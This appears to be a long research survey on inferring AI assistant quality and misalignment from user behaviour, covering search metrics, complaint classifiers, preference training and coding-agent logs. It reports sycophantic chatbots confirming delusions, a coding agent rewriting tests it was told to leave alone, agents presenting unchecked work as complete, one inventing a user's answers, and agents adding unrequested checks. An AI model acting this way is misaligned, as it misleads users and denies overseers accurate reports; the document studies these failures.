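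Pew's comparison doesn't establish that the summaries caused the difference. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who ask a question may need only one fact and stop once they have it, with or without a summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues reanalysed the data, adjusting for the length and wording of the search and for differences between people. Sessions were still more likely to end on pages with a summary, but the researchers state that their data can't support causal claims.

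In their model, the odds that a session ended were about 60% higher with a summary for simple keyword searches, but only about 20% higher for similar searches phrased as questions. This makes the satisfied-user explanation less obvious, because if summaries ended sessions mainly by answering people, one might have expected a bigger difference for questions than for keywords. However, Google had been answering many questions directly on the page for years before AI Overviews, which might explain why a summary added less there.

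The measurements are also rough. Pew reran the searches in April to see which produced summaries, and some pages will have changed since users saw them in March. It also counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds, even if they had given up on Google and opened a chatbot app.

Separating satisfied users from frustrated ones requires looking at what happened before they left. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) did this at Microsoft in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*. Trained judges watched recordings of search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded. They judged that 53% of the 1,895 queries without a click had succeeded and that 6.5% of the 5,009 queries with a click had failed. The sample contained extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these aren't the rates for ordinary searches. The judges also inferred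 satisfaction without asking the users.

Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to make the same judgement from behaviour alone. It counts leaving without a click as a success if the person spent a reasonable time on the page, didn't scroll far and didn't rephrase the query in a way that suggests they were struggling. On queries without a click, it scored 68%, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for an older rule. The measure changed how Microsoft interpreted at least one experiment, in which a new ranking model had increased clicks but appeared to reduce the number of people who found their answer on the page. The team kept working on the ranking model instead of launching it straight away.

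Even this measure can fail when the change being tested alters the behaviour being measured. For example, a redesigned page can make everybody scroll more, whether or not they are struggling. Microsoft therefore doesn't use the measure for experiments that affect whether the data it needs are available.

### When worse results increase use

People may use a product more because it has got worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads now looked better than the ordinary results. The bug therefore improved the two measures that Bing's executives most wanted to raise, share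 of all searches and revenue.

Kohavi and colleagues explained the paradox by splitting the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Researchers fix the number of users in an experiment when they assign people to groups, so that number can't show whether people like the product. Queries per session can rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues recommended as the main measure to increase, on the assumption that satisfied people come back more often. In a hypothetical example, a user who has 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each makes 20 queries in total. If a bug raises her queries per session to 2.3 but puts her off slightly, so that she has only 9.8 sessions, she makes 22.5. Her total queries rise by 13% even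 though she uses the product less often.

Counting messages per user can make a worse chatbot look better, since a vague answer leads to a follow-up question. Counting sessions per user is safer but takes longer to show an effect. Across about 4,000 Microsoft experiments, Hwang and colleagues' measure gave a statistically significant result about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did. In a set of 12 experiments where sessions per user had clearly changed, their measure moved in the same direction in seven, showed no clear change in four and moved in the opposite direction in one. Neither measure records satisfaction directly, so the comparison can't show which was right in the last case.

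Some avoidance takes months to develop. Google's search advertising team studied ads blindness, in which people gradually learn to ignore ads. This is a form of quiet non-compliance, because the user stays and the ads still appear. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why an ordinary experiment has trouble detecting it. Showing more ads immediately changes how often people click, and this effect is usually much larger than the effect of people slowly learning to ignore the ads.

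The researchers solved this by comparing people who see the same ads today but saw different ads in the past. One group gets the extra ads for months. Each day, the researchers also show the extra ads to a second group, newly drawn from people who normally see the usual number. If the first group clicks on 4.5% of the ads and the second clicks on 5%, the long exposure has made people 10% less likely to click. The researchers could also wait until the experiment ended, show both groups the usual ads again and see whether a difference remained.

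The studies typically ran for about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the ads and found that people's willingness to click moved towards a new level in each case, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, reports that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove this change. In response, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the team says benefited both users and the business.

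Random assignment detected the avoidance here and came close to explaining it, because the team had tested many changes and could see that ad quality predicted the result. Doing the same for a chatbot would require separate long experiments that vary accuracy, length, flattery and speed. The comparison also shows that two weeks can reveal little about AI Overviews, because people may later learn to scroll past them, as they did with ads, or come to rely on them more.

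### When people misjudge what helps them

In all these cases, researchers had to guess from behaviour whether a system was good for its users. In other experiments, researchers compared people's choices with a verifiable result and found that people sometimes avoid a system that would help them.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, usually their own. One task was to predict how well MBA students would do. People earned more for choosing accurate forecasts, so the model's objective matched theirs. Some participants first watched the model make a series of forecasts and saw how far off each one was. These participants were less likely to choose the model, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

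An assistant that makes its errors easy to see may therefore lose more users than a less accurate one whose errors go unnoticed, which makes avoidance harder to interpret.

Later experiments qualified the finding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. An analyst therefore can't correct the figures by subtracting a fixed dislike of algorithms, because that dislike depends on whether people have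 seen the system fail, what they can use instead and how much control they keep.

People can also prefer a system that serves them badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues released as a preprint in 2025, examined chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants either read a chatbot's response to a quarrel or talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covered three experiments with 2,405 people and reached the same conclusions.

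A company that judged these two chatbots by user reactions would choose the flattering one, much as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update it had to withdraw in 2025. The experiments measured what people said about using the chatbot again, so we don't know how many would have returned weeks later. Some might have stopped using it once the quarrel got worse. But the other person in the quarrel is also harmed and doesn't decide whether the user returns to the chatbot.

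These users may have got the support they wanted in the moment, but, as with the party guest's crisps, they might not want it on reflection. Their willingness to return isn't reliable evidence that they would.

Users can misjudge a tool's benefit even when it is as concrete as time saved. In 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The trial used tools from early 2025 that were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still instructive.

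After the trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the study. If they wanted only speed, this was a mistake. But they may also have found the work less tiring with AI, or wanted to learn a tool they expected to improve. Their continued use was evidence that they valued something about the tool, but not that it made them faster.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, though both margins of error included a slight slowdown. METR thought the true savings were probably larger because programmers had started to avoid working without AI. Some declined to take part for this reason, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to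 do without it. If AI helped most on those tasks, leaving them out made the estimated savings too small. METR decided to redesign the experiment. Nobody can measure the time AI saves on a task that a programmer refuses to do without it, and the refusal alone is weak evidence of how much time it saves, since the programmers in the first trial had also been sure that AI was making them faster.

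## Dissatisfaction and approval in chat logs

Researchers have to guess why a searcher leaves AI Mode or a programmer refuses to work without an AI tool. But people who keep talking to a chatbot sometimes type what they dislike about its answer. These complaints might help show whether the assistant pursued the wrong objective, lacked ability, or gave unwanted help, if researchers can find them among millions of other messages.

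### Sorting complaints into types

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) proposed the four types of negative feedback that Liu and colleagues later used, plus a type for praise. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot to use her meeting notes to write to a client about the shipping date. The draft promises Friday and leaves out the security review. She sends these messages as the chatbot tries again.

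| Type of feedback | What Dana types | Cases found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "Tell the client when we ship, going by my notes" | 37 |
| Make aware without correction | "That's still wrong" | 13 |
| Make aware with correction | "No, Friday depends on the security review" | 18 |
| Ask for clarification | "And when does the review finish?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Perfect, thanks" | 9 |

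The counts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 AI models. One of the researchers took 300 conversations, set aside those that were offensive or not in English, and found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. A second person relabelled some of the conversations, and the two agreed on what counted as feedback with a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

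Dana's correction is the most useful of these messages for finding misalignment because it specifies the missing condition, whereas "That's still wrong" could follow almost any fault. Requests for clarification are much weaker evidence, and sometimes they aren't complaints. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The researchers' program labelled this a request for clarification, while the human reader had taken it for a new question.

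Even a clear complaint may reflect the user's preferences more than a fault in the assistant. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had an AI model label each complaint in a set of real conversations by whether it would matter to everyone who asked the same question. The model labeled only 48% as mattering to everyone. The rest reflected personal wishes, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A count that includes such complaints will overstate how often the assistant gets things wrong.

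### How classifier errors distort a complaint rate

Chat logs can contain a million conversations, too many for people to read, so researchers have AI models label them. To test how well this works, Liu and colleagues labelled by hand every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS, where most users came to compare chatbots and often gave them odd tests, and 34 came from WildChat, where users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations for about half of the set. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact type.

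They then gave the same messages to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It flagged 36% of the messages that were feedback (recall), and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback (precision). These figures include praise, but praise was rare.

A program that flagged messages at random would have had about the same precision, because more than 60% of the messages contained feedback by the researchers' own labels. Feedback was so common partly because the LMSYS conversations were ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found some. In ordinary traffic, where complaints are rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false.

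A classifier with a recall of 35.9% and a precision of 61.1% can hide a large change in how satisfied people are. Suppose 600 of 1,000 messages contain a complaint. The classifier catches 215 of them and wrongly flags about 137 of the other 400, a false-alarm rate of 34%. If a better assistant halves the number of complaints, and the classifier's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it still flags about 350 messages, almost as many as before.

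| | True complaints | Complaints caught | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 600 | 215 | 137 | 352 |
| Better assistant | 300 | 108 | 240 | 348 |

The measured complaint rate barely moves, from 35.2% to 34.8%. In general,

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

An analyst who knows both error rates can solve this for the true rate:

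true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The denominator here is only about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of about 60 points in the estimate. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same error would change the estimate by only 1.2 points.

Today's models can presumably do much better than GPT-4o-mini did, but even a good classifier can give misleading results if its error rates differ between the two assistants being compared. Suppose a fifth of messages are complaints, and a friendlier assistant leads people to phrase them more gently, so the classifier's recall drops from 90% to 70%. If false positives add 4 percentage points in both cases, the measured complaint rate falls from 22% to 18% even though users are just as dissatisfied. To catch this, analysts would have to label a fresh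 sample by hand for each new version of the assistant.

### What draws complaints and what draws praise

Liu and colleagues ruled out refusals and badly written requests as major causes of complaints. They also scored requests for toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language. Requests that led to complaints were no more toxic than a random sample in WildChat and only slightly more toxic in LMSYS.

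They conclude that most complaints came from unsatisfying answers, which seems right. But an answer can be unsatisfying because the model lacked the skill or because training gave it the wrong goal. These tests don't distinguish between the two causes, so somebody has to read what the users wrote.

In both LMSYS and WildChat, the requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read them and found that people tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. Many of the praised replies in LMSYS came from jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do something its rules forbid, and the users were encouraging it to go further. WildChat also had more ordinary praise, since the requests that drew it were better written than average. Training a model to earn praise would therefore reward it for breaking rules as well as for good work.

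### Training on complaints

If complaints show where a model fails, training on them should improve the model. Liu and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests and trained the small models to imitate these answers. In one condition the requests were random, and in another they were requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. In a third, GPT-4o-mini also saw the complaint, so that it could fix what the user disliked.

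GPT-4 graded the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. These are the scores for training on WildChat conversations:

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
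| To requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| To the same kind of request, with the complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint improved results on MT-Bench but worsened them on WildBench. With LMSYS conversations, results on WildBench worsened again, while those on MT-Bench improved little or not at all. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. Complaints often concern something the user left unsaid, so a model trained on them may learn to guess at unstated wishes when it should follow the instructions.

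Alternatively, the grader may have been at fault. In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took good answers and inserted errors, some of which resembled the meeting summariser's fault. For example, a command to delete a database's inactive accounts lost its condition and became a command to delete every account. A strong AI model repaired 96% of the answers when it saw simulated feedback explaining the error and 86% when it didn't. A weaker model repaired 78% with the feedback and 43% without it. With complaints from real conversations, the stronger model resolved 89% with the feedback and 70% without it, and the weaker one resolved 53% and 26%.

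The researchers then selected the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which version was better. They gave the judge the request but not the complaint. For real conversations, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time when the stronger model had written both versions, and 54% when the weaker model had. Style apparently influenced its choices, and it had trouble detecting errors that a similar model couldn't fix without feedback.

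The figures for real conversations are shaky, because human checkers often disagreed with the automated verdict on whether an answer had resolved the complaint (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors). But Saito and colleagues found something similar using users' own reports of dissatisfaction. GPT-5.1 scored about 20 when it saw only the chatbot's reply, close to the 18 expected from guessing, and about 26 when it saw only the user's next message. A company that tests its summariser only with AI judges could therefore miss a fault that its users are complaining about.

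*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging training results. Its method relies mainly on complaints because they are more common than praise. GPT-4 labelled about 89,000 WildChat conversations and found that users showed dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. The researchers first train a model on 491 cases in which a user disliked one reply and then liked a revised one. In each later round, the latest version of the model writes a new reply to every request whose original reply drew a complaint, then learns to prefer its new reply to the original.

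The learning step uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the new reply and y⁻ is the one the user disliked. π is the probability the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy gives it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets the scale. At the start the two models agree, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the new reply twice as likely and the disliked one half as likely, then with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

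If y⁺ and y⁻ are nearly the same, pushing one up and the other down cancels out and the model learns little. This happens to methods in which the model writes both replies, because they grow more alike as it improves. Wang and colleagues avoid it by always keeping a real disliked reply on one side. After two rounds on the full set of complaints, two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model had improved:

| | Smaller model, before | After | Larger model, before | After |
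|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench score | 48.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
| Wins against a reference model (AlpacaEval 2) | 37.7% | 46.6% | 36.7% | 45.3% |
| The same, corrected for length | 39.7% | 42.7% | 43.6% | 44.9% |

Correcting for answer length removes much of the gain in wins. After training, the smaller model's answers on WildBench were 10% longer and the larger model's were 22% longer, and AI judges tend to favour long answers.

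It is also unclear how much the users contributed. Hiding the complaint while the model wrote its new reply made little difference (the smaller model scored 51.0 on WildBench instead of 51.7), so the complaints were useful mainly for identifying which replies to avoid. The larger model did slightly better, at 59.3, with a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated the replies and no users were involved. The WildChat replies also came from older GPT models, and a newer model might benefit from learning to avoid almost any of them. Training with randomly chosen old replies in place of the disliked ones would show how much the dissatisfaction adds.

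Wang and colleagues checked that their training didn't make the model easier to jailbreak or more toxic. But AI judges graded all the answers, and no users tried the trained models, so we don't know whether people would have complained less, or whether fewer complaints would have meant they were getting what they wanted.

### Approval of conversations that may do harm

Complaints at least show that somebody was unhappy, but approval is harder to interpret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values, which they call disempowerment potential.

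In some of the worst conversations, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, it called the user's partner toxic and told the user to leave, or wrote romantic messages for the user to send word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait.

A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential was most common for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

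The rates are rough estimates, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. Over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a grader that always answered "mild" would meet that standard for everything except severe cases. Severe cases are also so rare that even a low error rate could distort the results. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

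The researchers also took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, and the pattern was similar across subjects. This matters to developers who train on thumbs ratings, because a thumbs up is not evidence that a conversation was free of this risk and, if anything, is slight evidence of the opposite.

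One could object that potential for harm isn't actual harm. Someone who asks for a ready-made message may send it, get a good response from the recipient and not regret it. Sharma and colleagues also accept that the ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer. They can't tell how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison, and participants preferred the flattering chatbot, which left them less willing to repair a quarrel.

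The logs also contain some direct evidence of harm. In 0.048% of the December conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions. Most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. In the rated sample, conversations like these got more thumbs up than average, as one would expect if users didn't know they had been misled.

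In another 0.018% of conversations, users had taken actions that didn't seem to be their own, typically by sending a message the chatbot had drafted. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Rated conversations of this kind got far fewer thumbs up than average, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret. Still, the ratings turned negative only where users had noticed the harm and returned to the same conversation to talk about it. Someone who regrets a message a week later, away from the chatbot, still appears satisfied in the log.

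User approval may not directly shape a model's behaviour, because developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people will like, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 requests that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones an Anthropic preference model scored highest. Selecting those replies barely changed the rate of disempowerment. This suggests the preference model was less biased than the raw ratings, but didn't correct the problem.

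The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025. The researchers can't say why, but one explanation they suggest applies to any feedback log. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people give ratings because of mistakes, so the share of ratings that involve other problems can rise even if those problems are no more common than before.

### What users leave unsaid

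Text logs contain the least evidence about users who leave silently or carry on as if nothing had happened. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that in 79% of the cases where the AI had failed, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. They then replaced the old replies with ones from three current models. Failures became much rarer, but the great majority of those that remained were still invisible by their definition. Users never saw the new replies, so the comparison can't show how they would have reacted.

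Some of these users presumably noticed the failure and didn't mention it, while others had no way to notice. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes a "silent mismatch", in which the AI pursues a different goal from the user's but gives an answer plausible enough that neither side remarks on it. "Ship on Friday" is an example. This kind of failure matters most for detecting misalignment, because an AI that skilfully pursues the wrong objective will tend to produce plausible answers.

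The method of collecting feedback excludes still more people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped every conversation with only one question and one answer, because feedback can only appear in a later message. That left about 334,000 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so two thirds couldn't count as complaints however bad the answer was. Their scheme also omits a category from earlier research for users who ignore an error and continue. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, researchers found 48 errors but only 11 cases of feedback.

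Some of the missing evidence may be outside the text. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) explores whether mouse movements and eye tracking can reveal what people think of a reply as they read it. Programmers who use coding agents also leave a record in the code they keep or discard. But mouse movements can show at most that Dana hesitated over a line, and she won't hesitate over one that looks right.

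Suppose 100 people get an answer that serves the wrong goal, and 20 of them notice and complain. The next version of the chatbot makes the same mistake but writes more smoothly, and only 10 complain. Even a perfect classifier of complaints would show that they had halved, although all 100 people still got an answer that served the wrong goal.

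## Interruptions, corrections and discarded code from coding agents

In a chat log, a fault leaves a trace only if the user notices it and says so. Coding agents, which edit a project's files and run commands for a programmer, leave more evidence. Suppose Sam asks one to fix how an app displays dates and tells it not to change the tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. One test keeps failing, so the agent rewrites it. Sam stops the agent, types "I said leave the tests alone", and discards that edit before saving the rest.

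The record now contains the request, each step the agent took, Sam's reaction and the code Sam kept. An analyst can see that the agent broke a clear instruction and that breaking it made the failing test pass. This suggests the agent was trying to pass the test more than to make the app work. Even if Sam had said nothing, the record would still include the discarded edit.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected records like this for *SWE-chat* from programmers who publish their projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. These programmers had installed Entire, a tool that stores each agent session next to the code it produced. Whenever they commit a change, saving it to the project's permanent history, the tool identifies which lines the agent wrote. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users.

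### How much of the agent's code programmers keep

The share of agent-written code that survived into a commit rose from 44.3% in the first version of the data, from April 2026, to 59.4% in the latest. Agents may have improved in between, but the collection also more than tripled in size, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 69%. The two figures therefore come from different groups of programmers using a different mix of agents.

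The measure of missing code includes lines that the agent later replaced itself, so not all of it was rejected by somebody. But in the April data, the largest loss by far was code that programmers deleted before committing, about 42% of everything the agents wrote. To see whether programmers had really discarded this code, Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code never reappeared in the commit in any form. Even so, programmers may discard code without disapproving of it, for example when they ask for a throwaway script to track down a bug or for two designs to compare.

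Kept code is also ambiguous evidence of how well an agent worked. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. In the April data, 59% of the agent's code survived in these sessions, compared with 38% in sessions where the programmer wrote some of the code too. The agents may have done better work in the vibe-coding sessions, or the programmers may have checked it less.

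Security checks give some support to the second explanation. In the latest data, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, 0.15 in commits that people and agents wrote together, and 0.12 in commits that people wrote alone. The comparison is rough, because a third of the problems were violations of a single rule about how projects link to outside build tools, and vibe coders may work on different kinds of project. But it does show that code with a high survival rate can still be worse.

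Programmers also approve actions they haven't examined closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking at it closely. Approval is therefore weak evidence that the developer wanted the action.

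### Sessions that never reach the record

The Entire tool publishes a session only if the programmer commits something. A programmer who gives up on the agent and discards all the code leaves no log, so the data omit the clearest cases of disengagement. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by the members that remain.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the missing sessions probably make agents look more successful and efficient than they are. The size of the effect depends on how many sessions are missing. An AI model had scored each recorded session for success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If abandoned sessions deserve a score of 0 and make up a share m of all sessions, then

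average over all sessions = (1 − m) × 73.2

| Share of all sessions that are missing | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows the real share of missing sessions. Scoring them 0 is also harsh, because an abandoned session may have taught the programmer something about the problem. But the same arithmetic applies to the code. If 30% of the agents' code was in missing sessions and none of it survived, the overall share that survived would fall from 59.4% to 41.6%.

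Missing sessions can make growing avoidance look like progress. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 80 go well and score 85, while 20 go badly and score 25. If programmers commit something in every session, the recorded average is 73. If they instead abandon half of the bad sessions before committing anything, the recorded average rises to (80 × 85 + 10 × 25)/90, or about 78, even though the agent is no better.

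The people in the data are also unusual, because they adopted a new tool early and were willing to publish their conversations. About 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes the tool. By comparison, *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) describes a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026 covering 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions. Most programmers work on private code, where they may be either more or less tolerant of an agent's behavior.

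### What counts as pushback

A turn is one message from the user and the agent's work in response. In the latest SWE-chat data, users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in another 45.7%, about half of all turns in total. The April paper reported pushback in 39% of turns. Between the two versions, programmers apparently kept more of the code but also objected more often. The change in who contributed could explain both, but an analyst using only one of these measures would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one it was.

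Baumann and colleagues define pushback as corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work. Their definition of a correction includes messages in which users change their own requirements, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", even though these users have found no fault with the agent.

The count also depends on a small AI model that labels whether each message is pushback. Its labels matched human labels in 79 of 100 test cases, while two people labelling independently agreed 94% of the time. The true rate of pushback could be as low as 25% if all the model's errors were false positives, or as high as 67% if they were all missed pushback. The two kinds of error probably cancel out to some extent, but the sample is too small to show how much.

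Pushback also varies with the task. It reached 74% for work on the visual side of an app, where people often can't describe what they want until they see a version they don't like, so frequent correction may be a normal part of the work. Interruptions can be routine too. Claude Code uses a special step to present a finished plan to the user, and that step accounts for only 0.1% of agents' actions but comes immediately before 14.7% of interruptions. Users apparently read the plan and redirect the agent before it has changed any code.

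### Which failures point to a wrong objective

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, count a breakdown as misalignment only if the developer visibly corrects the agent or objects. Their 20,574 sessions include 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent. The rest came from developers who had saved their chats with agents using another tool, SpecStory.

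An AI model read each session and extracted 29,896 possible episodes of misalignment. The researchers checked 100 of these and found that the model often flagged behaviour based only on its own assessment, when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. In other cases, whether the agent was at fault depended on files missing from the log. The researchers therefore had a model re-examine the evidence for every episode, which cut the total to 16,118. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

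That precision means the developer did object to something the agent had done. We can't tell from it whether the agent's objective was wrong, because the definition covers any failure to do what the developer asked or meant, including ordinary bugs. The types of failure are better evidence of whether it was. An episode can belong to more than one type.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Most common cause, where reported |
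|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit rule | 38% | It failed to follow a clear instruction (74%) |
| It misread the request | 27% | The request was vague (44%) |
| It misreported its own work | 23% | Unclear from the log (48%) |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% | Unclear from the log (50%) |
| It misdiagnosed the problem | 12% | It acted before gathering enough information (41%) |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10% | It widened the task (67%) |
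| It ran malformed commands | 3% | |

Faulty code and malformed commands look like weak ability, since the agent was attempting the right task. Many requests are misread because the developer left them unclear. In one case, a developer asked for a long list to be split into pages, and the agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. A more careful agent might have asked which the developer meant, but Claude Code asked a question in only about 3% of turns in SWE-chat.

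Broken rules are a better place to look for a wrong objective, because the developer had already said what they wanted. Tang and colleagues most often attribute them to failure to follow a clear instruction, which mostly restates the problem. They describe this as a residual category, so it could include an agent that lost track of the rule as well as one that put finishing the task ahead of it. A separate category, in which the agent's usual practice overrode an explicit preference, comes closer to a wrong objective. For example, one agent kept adding safety checks to a script the developer wanted as short as possible. This category accounts for only 2% of episodes, but the cause labels are among the least reliable, with the two experts agreeing on them 65% of the time.

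One way to separate the causes would be to check whether breaking the rule gained the agent anything. Sam's agent got a pass it couldn't get otherwise by rewriting the test. An agent that merely forgets instructions should break rules about naming variables as often as rules that keep it from finishing a task. Tang and colleagues give examples of violations that benefit the agent and violations that don't. Some agents marked tasks as done without waiting for approval as instructed, which makes work look finished sooner. Others kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, which only delays the work. The study doesn't report how often each kind occurs.

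Misreporting seems to be stronger evidence of misalignment, because the errors run in one direction. Tang and colleagues found that agents consistently presented partial or unchecked work as complete. An agent that was simply bad at judging its work would probably also report some successes as failures. However, a dataset built from complaints would contain mostly exaggerated success even if agents made both errors equally often, because developers have more reason to complain when an agent says broken code works than when it says working code has failed.

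For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce had an AI model compare what each agent told its user with the test results, error messages and other evidence in the log, rather than relying on complaints. Transluce found severe exaggeration of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a product, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them to a file that other agents would treat as final, and the user asked where the answers had come from.

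An exaggeration counted as severe only if it was more than an honest mistake such as misreading a test summary. Greater skill at reading tests wouldn't stop an agent from reporting success after it had read that a test failed. The 1.8% is therefore better evidence about agents' objectives than the 23% in the table, which is a share of complaints rather than of sessions and includes honest mistakes. The method can also detect exaggerations that no user has noticed. But it can't show whether agents are biased towards good news in general, because the researchers looked only for overstatement.

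### A falling rate and a changing mix

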